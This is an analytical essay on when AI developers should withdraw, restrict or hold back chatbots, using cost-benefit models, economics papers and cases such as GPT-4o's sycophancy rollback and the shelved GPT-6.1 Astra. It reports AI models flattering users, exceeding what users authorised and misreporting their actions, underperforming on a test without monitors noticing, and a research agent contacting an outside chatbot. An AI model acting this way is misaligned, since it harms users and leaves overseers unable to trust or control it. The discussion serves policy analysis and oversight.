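The formula covers only the harm that chatbots cause. A lonely person who stops using them altogether no longer gets their false answers, but might have been better off with someone or something to talk to.

GPT-4o's users had an unusually good substitute because GPT-5 was already in the same app. Going by the clinicians' ratings of the two models, withdrawing GPT-4o would have prevented about half of the bad answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, even if every user had switched to GPT-5.

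Fortune (2026) reported that a few users were setting up their own version of GPT-4o through the API before the retirement date. This may have been riskier than using ChatGPT, because a home-made version would probably lack the protections OpenAI had added there, such as sending sensitive conversations to another model. Open-weight models pose the same problem, since users can run them with no company watching for signs of danger.

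The argument that withdrawing a chatbot is pointless because people would just use another also weakens the argument that withdrawal deprives users of benefits. If a rival is similar enough to have the same faults, it will usually offer much the same help, so users lose little beyond the trouble of switching. A developer therefore can't consistently make the first argument while calling its chatbot irreplaceable. The protesters who said that nothing could replace GPT-4o unintentionally gave a reason to think withdrawing it would work, because if its flattery was unusual, they would encounter less of it elsewhere.

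### The excuse that works for everyone

The main objection to the substitution argument is that every developer can use it at once. Suppose five companies run equally faulty chatbots, each causing 1,000 bad outcomes a month. If one company withdraws its chatbot and its users spread across the other four, the total is still 5,000 a month. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would achieve nothing. Yet withdrawing all five chatbots would prevent all 5,000 bad outcomes if users had nowhere else to go.

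Defenders can answer that a company controls only its own product, and that the example shows why a regulator should act on all five together. This is a good answer, but defenders who give it concede that the companies' chatbots may deserve to be withdrawn. A company that relies on it can hardly oppose a rule that applied equally to its rivals.

The example also assumes that the other four companies don't react. They might repair their chatbots sooner after seeing a competitor withdraw one, particularly if they fear the same lawsuits. Or they might see the users they gain as a reward for staying online. The calculation depends heavily on which reaction occurs, and that is hard for outsiders to predict.

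There is also a moral objection to the substitution argument. A shop that sells contaminated food isn't excused because the shop next door sells it too. Anyone who accepts this will hold a developer responsible for the harm its own model does, whatever users would do without it. The argument can still establish that a withdrawal would help few people, but not that the developer is blameless for the fault or may stop trying to repair it.

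### Why a company might stop looking for faults

Developers find many faults by testing their own models, and outsiders often learn of these faults only because the developer publishes the results. If admitting a fault leads to a forced withdrawal, the developer has a reason to test less. Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault. Finding the fault early saves the developer $10 million in later damage, so the study is worth $3 million on average, which justifies paying for it. If disclosure also triggers a withdrawal costing $12 million, each discovery leaves the developer $2 million worse off, before counting the cost of the study.

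OpenAI's August 2025 admission about failing safeguards helps plaintiffs argue that the company knew of the danger. Its estimate of how many users talk about suicidal plans made headlines, which a company that had never counted would have avoided.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it gave improved successors and low use as its reasons. According to To Vima's copy of the Journal article, officials also said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over GPT-4o at the time, so it had little to gain by giving a safety reason publicly, though that doesn't prove it left the reason out to protect itself.

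Developers also have reasons to look for faults. An undiscovered fault can lead to a much larger scandal later, and a court may hold a company liable for a danger it should have known about. The threat of withdrawal can also make developers test harder before release, when finding a fault has milder consequences for them. How these effects balance out in practice is mostly guesswork.

Reporting duties can help if the law punishes concealment much more heavily than the fault itself. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders eventually discover a fault the company has hidden. A company that cares only about money will report the fault if

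$$\text{cost of admitting it} < q \times \text{cost of being caught hiding it}.$$

If a company has a 20% chance of being caught hiding a fault (*q* = 0.2), being caught has to cost it more than five times as much as admitting the fault. If every admission led automatically to a withdrawal that cost the company $100 million, the penalty for hiding a fault would have to exceed $500 million. It's easier to reduce the cost of admission, for instance by giving a company that reports promptly a fixed period to make repairs, unless people are in immediate danger. American aviation does something similar. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded.

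However, a duty to report covers only what a company knows, so it gives companies more reason not to look for faults. Lawmakers can close this gap by also requiring particular tests, or by letting independent researchers run them. They can also require companies to report serious user complaints, which companies receive whether or not they look for faults.

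## Weighing the two sides in one calculation

A single calculation can weigh the harm a fault does against the benefits people lose while a chatbot is offline, taking into account how quickly the fault can be repaired. The numbers below are invented, so a developer can't use them to decide what to do with a real chatbot, but they show which facts would change the answer.

Say the chatbot does good worth *b* a month. The fault starts out doing harm at a rate of *h* a month, in the same units, and that rate halves every *T* months. Over *H* months of constant use, the net value is

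$$bH - h\,\frac{T}{\ln 2}\left(1-2^{-H/T}\right).$$

The first part is the total good. The second adds up the shrinking harm as the earlier totals did, but only over the first *H* months. Months offline count as zero, since the chatbot then does neither good nor harm.

### Three policies over one year

Let *b* be 100 and *H* be 12. Engineers learn from use, so the harm halves every three months while people use the chatbot and only every six months while nobody does. The developer can choose among three policies:

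- stay online;
- withdraw the chatbot until its monthly harm would only equal its monthly benefit, then bring it back;
- serve 10% of users until that point, then everyone. The small group teaches the engineers as much as the whole public would, so the harm still halves every three months.

With *h* = 150, staying online does good worth 1,200 and harm worth 609, for a net value of 591. If the developer withdraws the chatbot, the monthly harm takes three and a half months to fall to 100. The remaining eight and a half months bring good worth 849 and harm worth 372, for a net value of 477. Under limited access, the monthly harm falls to 100 in about seven and a half weeks. The small group has a net loss of about 4 units in that time, and the rest of the year has a net value of 632, so the total is 628.

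| Policy | Net value, *h* = 150 | Net value, *h* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | 591 | −17 |
| Withdraw, with repair slower offline | 477 | 60 |
| Withdraw, with repair just as fast offline | 632 | 373 |
| Serve 10% of users, then everyone | 628 | 334 |

The best policy depends heavily on whether keeping the chatbot in use speeds up the repair. With *h* = 150, withdrawal is the worst policy if the repair slows down offline and the best if it doesn't.

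The better choice also depends on how bad the harm is. If the repair is slower offline, keeping the chatbot online is better than withdrawing it until *h* reaches about 270. So a chatbot that starts out doing two and a half times as much harm as good could be worth leaving up for the year, provided that use makes the repair twice as fast.

Limited access does well in both columns, but only because of the generous assumption that developers learn as much from a tenth of the users as from all of them. With *h* = 150, it does worse than staying online if the harm halves more slowly than about every 3.7 months during the trial. With *h* = 300, it does better than withdrawal as long as the harm halves at least every five months or so. The assumption seems reasonable for most faults, since a tenth of a billion users is 100 million people, and ten thousand testers are enough to find all but the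 rarest failures.

The rule for bringing the chatbot back online matters more than it seems to. If use speeds up the repair, waiting until harm has fallen to the level of benefit is too cautious. With *h* = 300, a developer that brought the chatbot back after about five months, with harm still at 168 a month, would end the year with a net benefit of 116, compared with 60 if it had waited.

The other is the choice of a one-year period. After 12 months, the chatbot that stayed online does harm worth 19 a month, while the one that went offline still does 56, because its repair started slowly. Over two years with *h* = 300, staying online is worth 1,107 and withdrawing 1,031, which reverses their one-year order. Limited access is still ahead, with 1,458. If withdrawing also caused a fixed loss, its total would be lower still, and a loss above 77 would put it behind staying online even in the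 one-year table.

### Different victims, lasting harm and missing numbers

The calculation subtracts the harm to some people from the benefit to others. A programmer who saves an hour a day doesn't compensate a stranger whose delusions the chatbot has fed. Someone who thinks harm should count double when it falls on people who never accepted the risk can change the table's 150 to 300, which makes withdrawal the better choice over one year. Anyone who believes a company may never knowingly impose such a risk will reject the subtraction altogether.

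Using a single calculation also lets a developer offset early harm with later good, although nobody can undo a death in the first month. It makes more sense to total irreversible harm separately. With *h* = 300 and a slower repair offline, that total is 1,217 for staying online, 438 for limited access and 189 for withdrawal. A developer could set a ceiling on serious injuries and choose the most valuable policy that stays below it. The developer would then choose limited access only if the ceiling allowed for the harm done during the trial and afterwards.

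Developers and researchers have rarely measured the inputs to this calculation. Studies of the Italian block reach different conclusions about what users lost, and nobody knows how many deaths chatbots cause. Estimates of *T* also vary widely. OpenAI's figure of a 65% fall in bad answers about suicide implies that they halved in a little over a month, whereas the BBC's two tests of answers about the news imply a halving time of 17 months. With *T* at 17 months and *h* = 150, staying online would be worth −223 over the year. The hardest input to measure is how much slower a repair would be without users, because developers seldom take a chatbot offline for long enough to find out.

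Counting offline months as zero is a simplification too, since many users would move to a rival with benefits and faults of its own.

### Reversibility and the value of waiting

The calculation so far applies when the developer knows about the fault and can reverse its decision at any time. But developers often don't know how harmful a model will be, and some decisions, such as publishing the weights, can't be reversed. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value". According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, it arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn.

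Suppose a new model has a 70% chance of doing good worth 10 a month and a 30% chance of being dangerous and doing net harm worth 20 a month. The developer will find out which after one month, and it counts the good and harm over the next ten months. If it publishes the weights now, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. If it waits a month and publishes only if the model is safe, the expected value is 0.7 × 90 = 63, which is 53 higher.

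That assumes the developer will learn the truth even if nobody uses the model. If people have to use the model for the developer to learn it, the developer will know no more after the month than before, and the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 180 = 9.

| Policy | The truth comes out with time | The truth comes out only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 10 |
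| Wait a month, then decide | 63 | 9 |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if it is dangerous | 64 | 64 |

Hosting does well in both columns because the developer can learn from users and still stop. It adds a month of possible harm and a month of possible benefit, which almost balance with these numbers. If the chatbot were more likely to be harmful, or its fault more dangerous, waiting would be better in cases where the developer could learn the truth without hosting it.

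The last row also assumes that the developer would withdraw a dangerous model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, repeats an older caution that a choice counts as an option only if its holder has a credible right to act later, a limited loss, and a real decision still to make. OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o at any time, but when it did, users protested and it brought the model back within days. If a developer would never withdraw a hosted model, hosting it is worth no more than 10, the value of publishing the weights.

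### Acemoglu and Lensman on going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the value to a whole economy of waiting to adopt a new technology, such as generative AI. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to the new one, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

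Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people more confident that none will come. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

With the values used in that example, a planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector switch when

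$$Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the sector's immediate gain, the output of the new technology (*Q<sub>N</sub>*) minus that of the old one (*Q<sub>O</sub>*). The bracket is what the sector loses over all future years if disaster strikes and it cannot switch back to the old technology. Here *δ* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and the two *g*'s are the technologies' growth rates. The planner multiplies the loss in the bracket by the probability that a disaster is coming (*μ*), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (*λ*), and the chance of being unable to switch back (*η*).

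Because *μ* falls over time and the gap between *Q<sub>N</sub>* and *Q<sub>O</sub>* widens, sectors should switch one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. In the example, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. Every sector has adopted the new technology after about 40 years.

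If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. As *g<sub>N</sub>* gets closer to the discount rate of 4%, the last fraction in the formula becomes very large, because the damage grows along with the technology. Delay also sacrifices less, since most of the benefit from a fast-growing technology lies far in the future. The safest sectors still adopt the faster technology earlier, because its better output makes early use more attractive there, while the riskiest sectors have to wait longer. Under the formula, the first sector switches after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one.

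The result holds only when the damage in a disaster exceeds the sector's output. When the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find instead that faster improvement justifies faster adoption. They also assume that damage grows in proportion to what the technology can do. That assumption fits agents fairly well, since a more capable agent can delete more files or break into more systems, but it fits hallucination less well, because a better chatbot may make fewer false statements. The first table in this section assumes that a chatbot's harm shrinks as engineers improve it, so the paper's surprising result doesn't apply to that table.

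In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them down. If the government can't tax each sector differently, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is to restrict its riskiest uses while leaving the rest of the service online.

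### Gans on learning by use

The economist Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto objects to the way people learn in that model. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), a planner chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* and, with probability *μ*, causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

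When adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt AI everywhere, see what happens, and drop it if it proves harmful. Let the second period count *v* times as much as the first. Full adoption is then worthwhile if

$$b-\mu d+v(1-\mu)b>0, \quad\text{or}\quad \mu<\frac{(1+v)\,b}{d+vb}.$$

With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *v* = 0.9, a planner who cannot learn from using AI should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If the planner can learn from use, the limit rises to about 39%. At 35%, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second, when AI continues only if it has proved safe.

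Irreversible adoption makes the planner more careful, though it doesn't always mean less adoption. With the same numbers and a 20% probability of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt AI fully, while one who learns by use should stop at about 69% and see what happens. At 28%, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt nothing, and one who learns by use should try AI in about 42% of the economy. Learning thus slows down the optimist and speeds up the mild pessimist. (Some formulas in the January 2024 draft contain slips, so these figures come from solving its payoff functions directly. Gans published the final version in 2025.)

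The model also includes attempts to limit the damage, for example by preparing defences against misinformation. When adoption is reversible, a smaller *d* makes it less valuable to find out whether AI is harmful, so better protection weakens the case for rushing adoption in order to learn. A developer with good filters on its chatbot can still argue for keeping it online because of its benefits, but has less reason to argue that everyone needs to use it as a test.

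### The assumption that separates them

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge about harm arrives with time, at a pace that doesn't depend on how many people use the technology. They call this a simplification, but argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and shows that it has no effect on how fast people should adopt AI in the first period if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning gives an optimistic planner a reason to delay. Learning by use does the same, as the 69% figure shows, so the reason to delay comes from irreversibility, not from how people learn. But only learning by use can also give a reason to speed up, and that reason is stronger if adoption is reversible.

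*Economic Policy*'s summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. This is convincing for harms that depend on how a whole society reacts, but only for some of a chatbot's own faults. Engineers can measure in a laboratory how often it invents a court case, but they can't find out there whether lonely people will come to depend on it.

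Environmental economists had the same dispute about forty years earlier, over whether to build on wild land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguished cases in which development itself produces the information from cases in which it doesn't. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but a biologist can study the medicinal value of plants without anyone clearing the forest. They agreed that the case for some development is stronger when only development produces the information. But a single exploratory well doesn't require an oil field, so they then asked how much development is needed to get the information.

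The case for rapid adoption is weaker on this second question. In Gans's model, each additional user adds the same amount to the chance of discovering harm, so when adoption is reversible, the planner should let either everyone or no one adopt. If instead a tenth of the economy is enough to reveal whether there is harm, a small trial can be better. At a 35% probability of harm, the trial is worth 0.545 and full adoption only 0.185. At 20%, full adoption is still better, at 0.92 against 0.74, because adoption is expected to do more good than harm in the first period. The trial is useful only when the expected harm exceeds the benefit, which is also when the limited-access policy in the first table keeps most users out.

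Gans recommends a different speed of adoption for the whole economy than Acemoglu and Lensman do, but they seem much closer on trials. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

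### Models from 2026

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make the size of the trial the main question. If *n* people take part, the chance of learning something useful is

$$\left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha<1,$$

until *n* reaches *κ*, the number at which a result is certain. The smaller *α* is, the more the first few users teach. With *α* = 0.5, a trial with a tenth of the necessary people has a 32% chance of success, and with *α* = 0.1 it has a 79% chance. A developer could estimate both numbers for a particular kind of fault by checking how many users it took to discover earlier ones.

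Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer should release a product to everyone if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, including harm to people who don't use it. Otherwise it should start with a limited trial, then release the product fully or withdraw it. Without regulation, companies run trials that are too large, because they ignore most of the harm to non-users and tend to be optimistic about the risk. The excess is greater when users overlook harm to themselves, since they will then pay full price for a product that is bad for them. Flattery by a chatbot is plausibly a harm that users overlook, although the paper doesn't discuss GPT-4o.

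The model works only if the company can reverse the first release. If it can't, a second decision after a trial is useless, and the regulator should allow the products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the others.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a company that learns by waiting and by doing at the same time. They describe the earlier papers as dealing with only one or the other. When a regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much risk it is willing to take, the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the company can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company that privately learns something worrying can still expand more slowly than the cap allows.

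The technology in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can't shrink once it has grown, so the model is of little help in deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot. It is more useful for deciding how quickly to admit new users, especially if popularity makes a later withdrawal politically or commercially impossible. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it becomes clear that the chatbot harms learning.

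Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that people can repair a harmful technology over time, and that repair is harder, or at least no easier, when the technology is in wider use. This is the reverse of the assumption in the first table. Wider use could make a chatbot harder to repair if its engineers are busy keeping a huge service running, or if each repair has to work for thousands of businesses. If the harm halved every six months online and every three months offline, with *h* = 150, staying online would be worth 226 and withdrawing would be worth 424.

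Who gets early access can matter as much as how many people do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, before any wider release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats this kind of decision as a contest between attackers and defenders. A public release gives both sides the new model, while a restricted release gives it only to defenders, leaving attackers a generation behind. Giving defenders a head start remained the best choice across the range of costs the paper examined. The benefit comes from keeping attackers out, which a developer couldn't do by admitting a random 10% of users.

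## How developers decide whether to release, keep or pull a model

Developers rarely publish anything like this calculation for a real chatbot, but they do publish accounts of how they review models, most of them about release decisions. OpenAI published one of the most detailed in May 2025, a week after it finished rolling out the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company described its usual checks and explained why they had not stopped the update.

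### OpenAI's checks in the spring of 2025

To update ChatGPT, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one candidate model. OpenAI put the candidate through offline evaluations, spot checks, safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their responses with those of users who keep the old one.

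| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat and personality | Informed the decision, as a rough measure of usefulness |
| Spot checks | Impressions of experienced staff who talked with the model | Informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations of misuse | Direct harm that malicious users could do and, for the most powerful models, help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | A failure could stop the launch |
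| Safety evaluations of the model's own behaviour | Hallucination and deception | Mostly tracked as a measure of progress |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Informed the decision |

A sycophantic chatbot harms well-meaning users, so it could pass tests for malicious use. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but didn't say whether a poor result on those tests could stop a launch.

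### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update was supposed to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

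The new version of GPT-4o did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

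The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It then watched early reactions for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. Engineers changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The flattering version was in use for five days at most.

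A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings and then used users' ratings to judge it. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on ratings makes the model more flattering, and judging it by ratings makes that look like an improvement.

Small tests may also reveal a chatbot's faults, despite the argument that only public use can. OpenAI tried the model on a small group first and missed the flattery, which became clear within a weekend of full release. But the test missed it because OpenAI was measuring users' approval. A few hundred people asked to describe what bothered them might well have noticed it. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback before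 a launch.

OpenAI also promised that its safety review would formally treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It added tests for sycophancy to the release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected users to notice hardly any difference.

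### GPT-6.1 Astra

Nearly 17 months later, OpenAI declined to release a model because of how it behaved. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

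In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. An agent with both faults might delete files nobody had asked it to touch and then tell the user it had only tidied a folder.

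The two faults make each other worse, because users rely on the agent's report to find out that it has overstepped. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of tasks and hides this from the user a tenth of the time. Users are then unaware of an overstep in 0.2% of tasks. If both rates rise by half, to 3% and 15%, the figure is 0.45%, more than twice as high. (OpenAI didn't publish the real rates with the announcement.)

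Jain also said that repairs involve a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when it runs into difficulties, in remarks quoted by Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. An agent that asks permission at every step is safe but not very useful, and giving it more independence also gives it more chances to overstep. This trade-off made the decision harder because people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

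Most of the academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. But Baronchelli said OpenAI hadn't released enough information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions, and warned that training a model to do better on the test it failed may not remove the underlying fault.

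Users lost very little, because GPT-6 Astra stayed online and they waited about two months at most for an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by early December. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. For several days, the company was therefore pausing research and holding back a new model while keeping the existing one running.

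### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is good evidence that OpenAI took seriously its promise that certain faults, including deception, would block a launch. By September 2026, the company also required a model to pass an evaluation before employees could use it in their ordinary work.

Still, holding back one model doesn't prove that OpenAI has kept the whole promise. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a security risk, and the company was dealing with several incidents in which its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It had strong reasons to hold this model back even without a promise about behaviour. A better test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that is popular, profitable and too flattering, and I know of no case where it has.

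GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards at this level but don't forbid release.

The new model was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and when researchers told it to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI released it anyway, having found that it behaved better overall. The company also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every outside use where the model uses tools, which required significant computing power.

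Monitorability wasn't on the 2025 list, so the release didn't strictly break the promise. But OpenAI needs good monitoring to find deception, and adding more monitoring helps less when the model can get past monitors. OpenAI accepted a decline in one respect in September and refused a decline in two others a few weeks later. Both decisions may have been right, since GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor in many other ways. Outsiders can't check whether they were, because OpenAI hasn't said how large a decline it will tolerate or which improvements can make up for it.

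The promise also contained no numbers. Every chatbot hallucinates, so hallucination can block a launch only above some limit. A limit of "no worse than the previous model" can let a fault grow from version to version. Suppose a model cheats in 12% of runs, and each of the next five versions is two percentage points worse. A comparison based on 475 runs of each model, as in the British government's tests, will usually miss a difference of two points. All five can therefore pass, even though the fifth cheats in 22% of runs. Comparing every new version with the best earlier one, or with a fixed ceiling, would prevent this drift.

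### What OpenAI's rules cover now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets the company's basic rules. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

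OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, which it considered outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by the European Union's AI Act.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence slows releases and said it had held back "models" that needed more time. EconoTimes names only one, GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders have no reliable count of how often OpenAI holds a model back.

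Another detailed account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what happens after release. OpenAI uses filters to block dangerous requests, and investigators and AI agents to find users who misuse its models. If a safeguard fails, the company investigates even if no one was harmed. These measures deal with individual requests, users and incidents. Neither account mentions a condition under which OpenAI would withdraw a model from the public.

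The company also has the technical means to stop a model. Its Control Room system, built for research, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. People usually take longer to give the order. On 20 September, monitors noticed within 15 minutes that a research agent was sending questions to an outside chatbot, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours. In April 2025, OpenAI also took longer to recognise that GPT-4o had a problem than to restore the older version.

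### How the other developers' rules compare

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the large developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before adequate safeguards are ready, internal and outside oversight, and schedules for testing, which can include tests after release. The table gives the main published rules of five companies, with the date of each version.

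| Developer | Who decides | What triggers a halt | Pulling a model already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, November 2026) | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Safeguards that are too weak for the model's capabilities, or a failed safety review | No stated condition |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A significant risk of catastrophe, if Anthropic also believes it is leading the race | An earlier version had an explicit rule, which the revision weakened |
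| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Internal safety councils | A dangerous capability without an adequate safety case | Review continues after release, but with no stated point for withdrawal |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | A risk that the company can't sufficiently reduce | A pause in "deployment" could include this, but the rule doesn't spell it out |
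| xAI (August 2025) | Staff whom the company makes responsible for particular risks | Failure to meet set scores on safety tests | Temporary shutdown if running the system makes a catastrophe materially more likely |

Anthropic used to have the clearest rule about removal. Its policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required safeguards at each one. Anthropic promised that if a model in use crossed a threshold and the company couldn't protect it adequately, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model and use a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

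In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally whenever safeguards fell behind. It now promises to delay development if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it committed to publishing regular risk reports. The revision also weakened the rule about removing models, which depended on the old thresholds and required safeguards. The new condition is hard to apply to a model already in use, since the harm a chatbot does to its users doesn't depend on whether its developer is ahead.

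Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, an internal body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Microsoft's executives have to weigh a model's remaining risks against its benefits. Microsoft's rule about pausing "development and deployment" is broad enough to cover withdrawing a model, but if the company wanted to keep a model running, it could read the rule as applying only to new releases.

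xAI comes closest to a real rule for withdrawal. It says it would fully shut down a system for a time if leaving it on would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, until it had worked out a narrower response. It is also unusual in setting a limit for dishonesty, but the limit is generous: a model must lie less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to do so.

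All five policies mainly concern catastrophes, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI. Flattery, hallucination and bad advice to a suicidal user would rarely trigger any of the halts in the table. Developers do act on such faults, but case by case. In July 2025, xAI switched off Grok's text replies on the social network X after the chatbot had praised Hitler. The company later blamed outdated instructions that had been active for 16 hours. Because everyone could see the posts, xAI was under pressure to act even without a written threshold. Faults that appear only in private conversations, as in the lawsuits over GPT-4o, create no such pressure until somebody makes the conversations public.

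### Why removing a model takes more evidence

It can be reasonable to demand more evidence for removing a model than for holding one back. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model is seriously faulty. If it is sound, it will do good worth *g*, and if it is faulty, it will do net harm worth *d*. Releasing it is better than holding it back if

$$(1-p)\,g-p\,d>0, \quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{g}{g+d}.$$

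Once people depend on the model, removing it also costs them *F* in disruption. Keeping it online is then better if

$$(1-p)\,g-p\,d>-F, \quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{g+F}{g+d}.$$

With *g* = 10, *d* = 40 and *F* = 15, the developer should release the model only if the probability of a serious fault is below 20%, but remove it only if the probability is above 50%. At 35%, the developer should hold back an unreleased model but leave a released one online.

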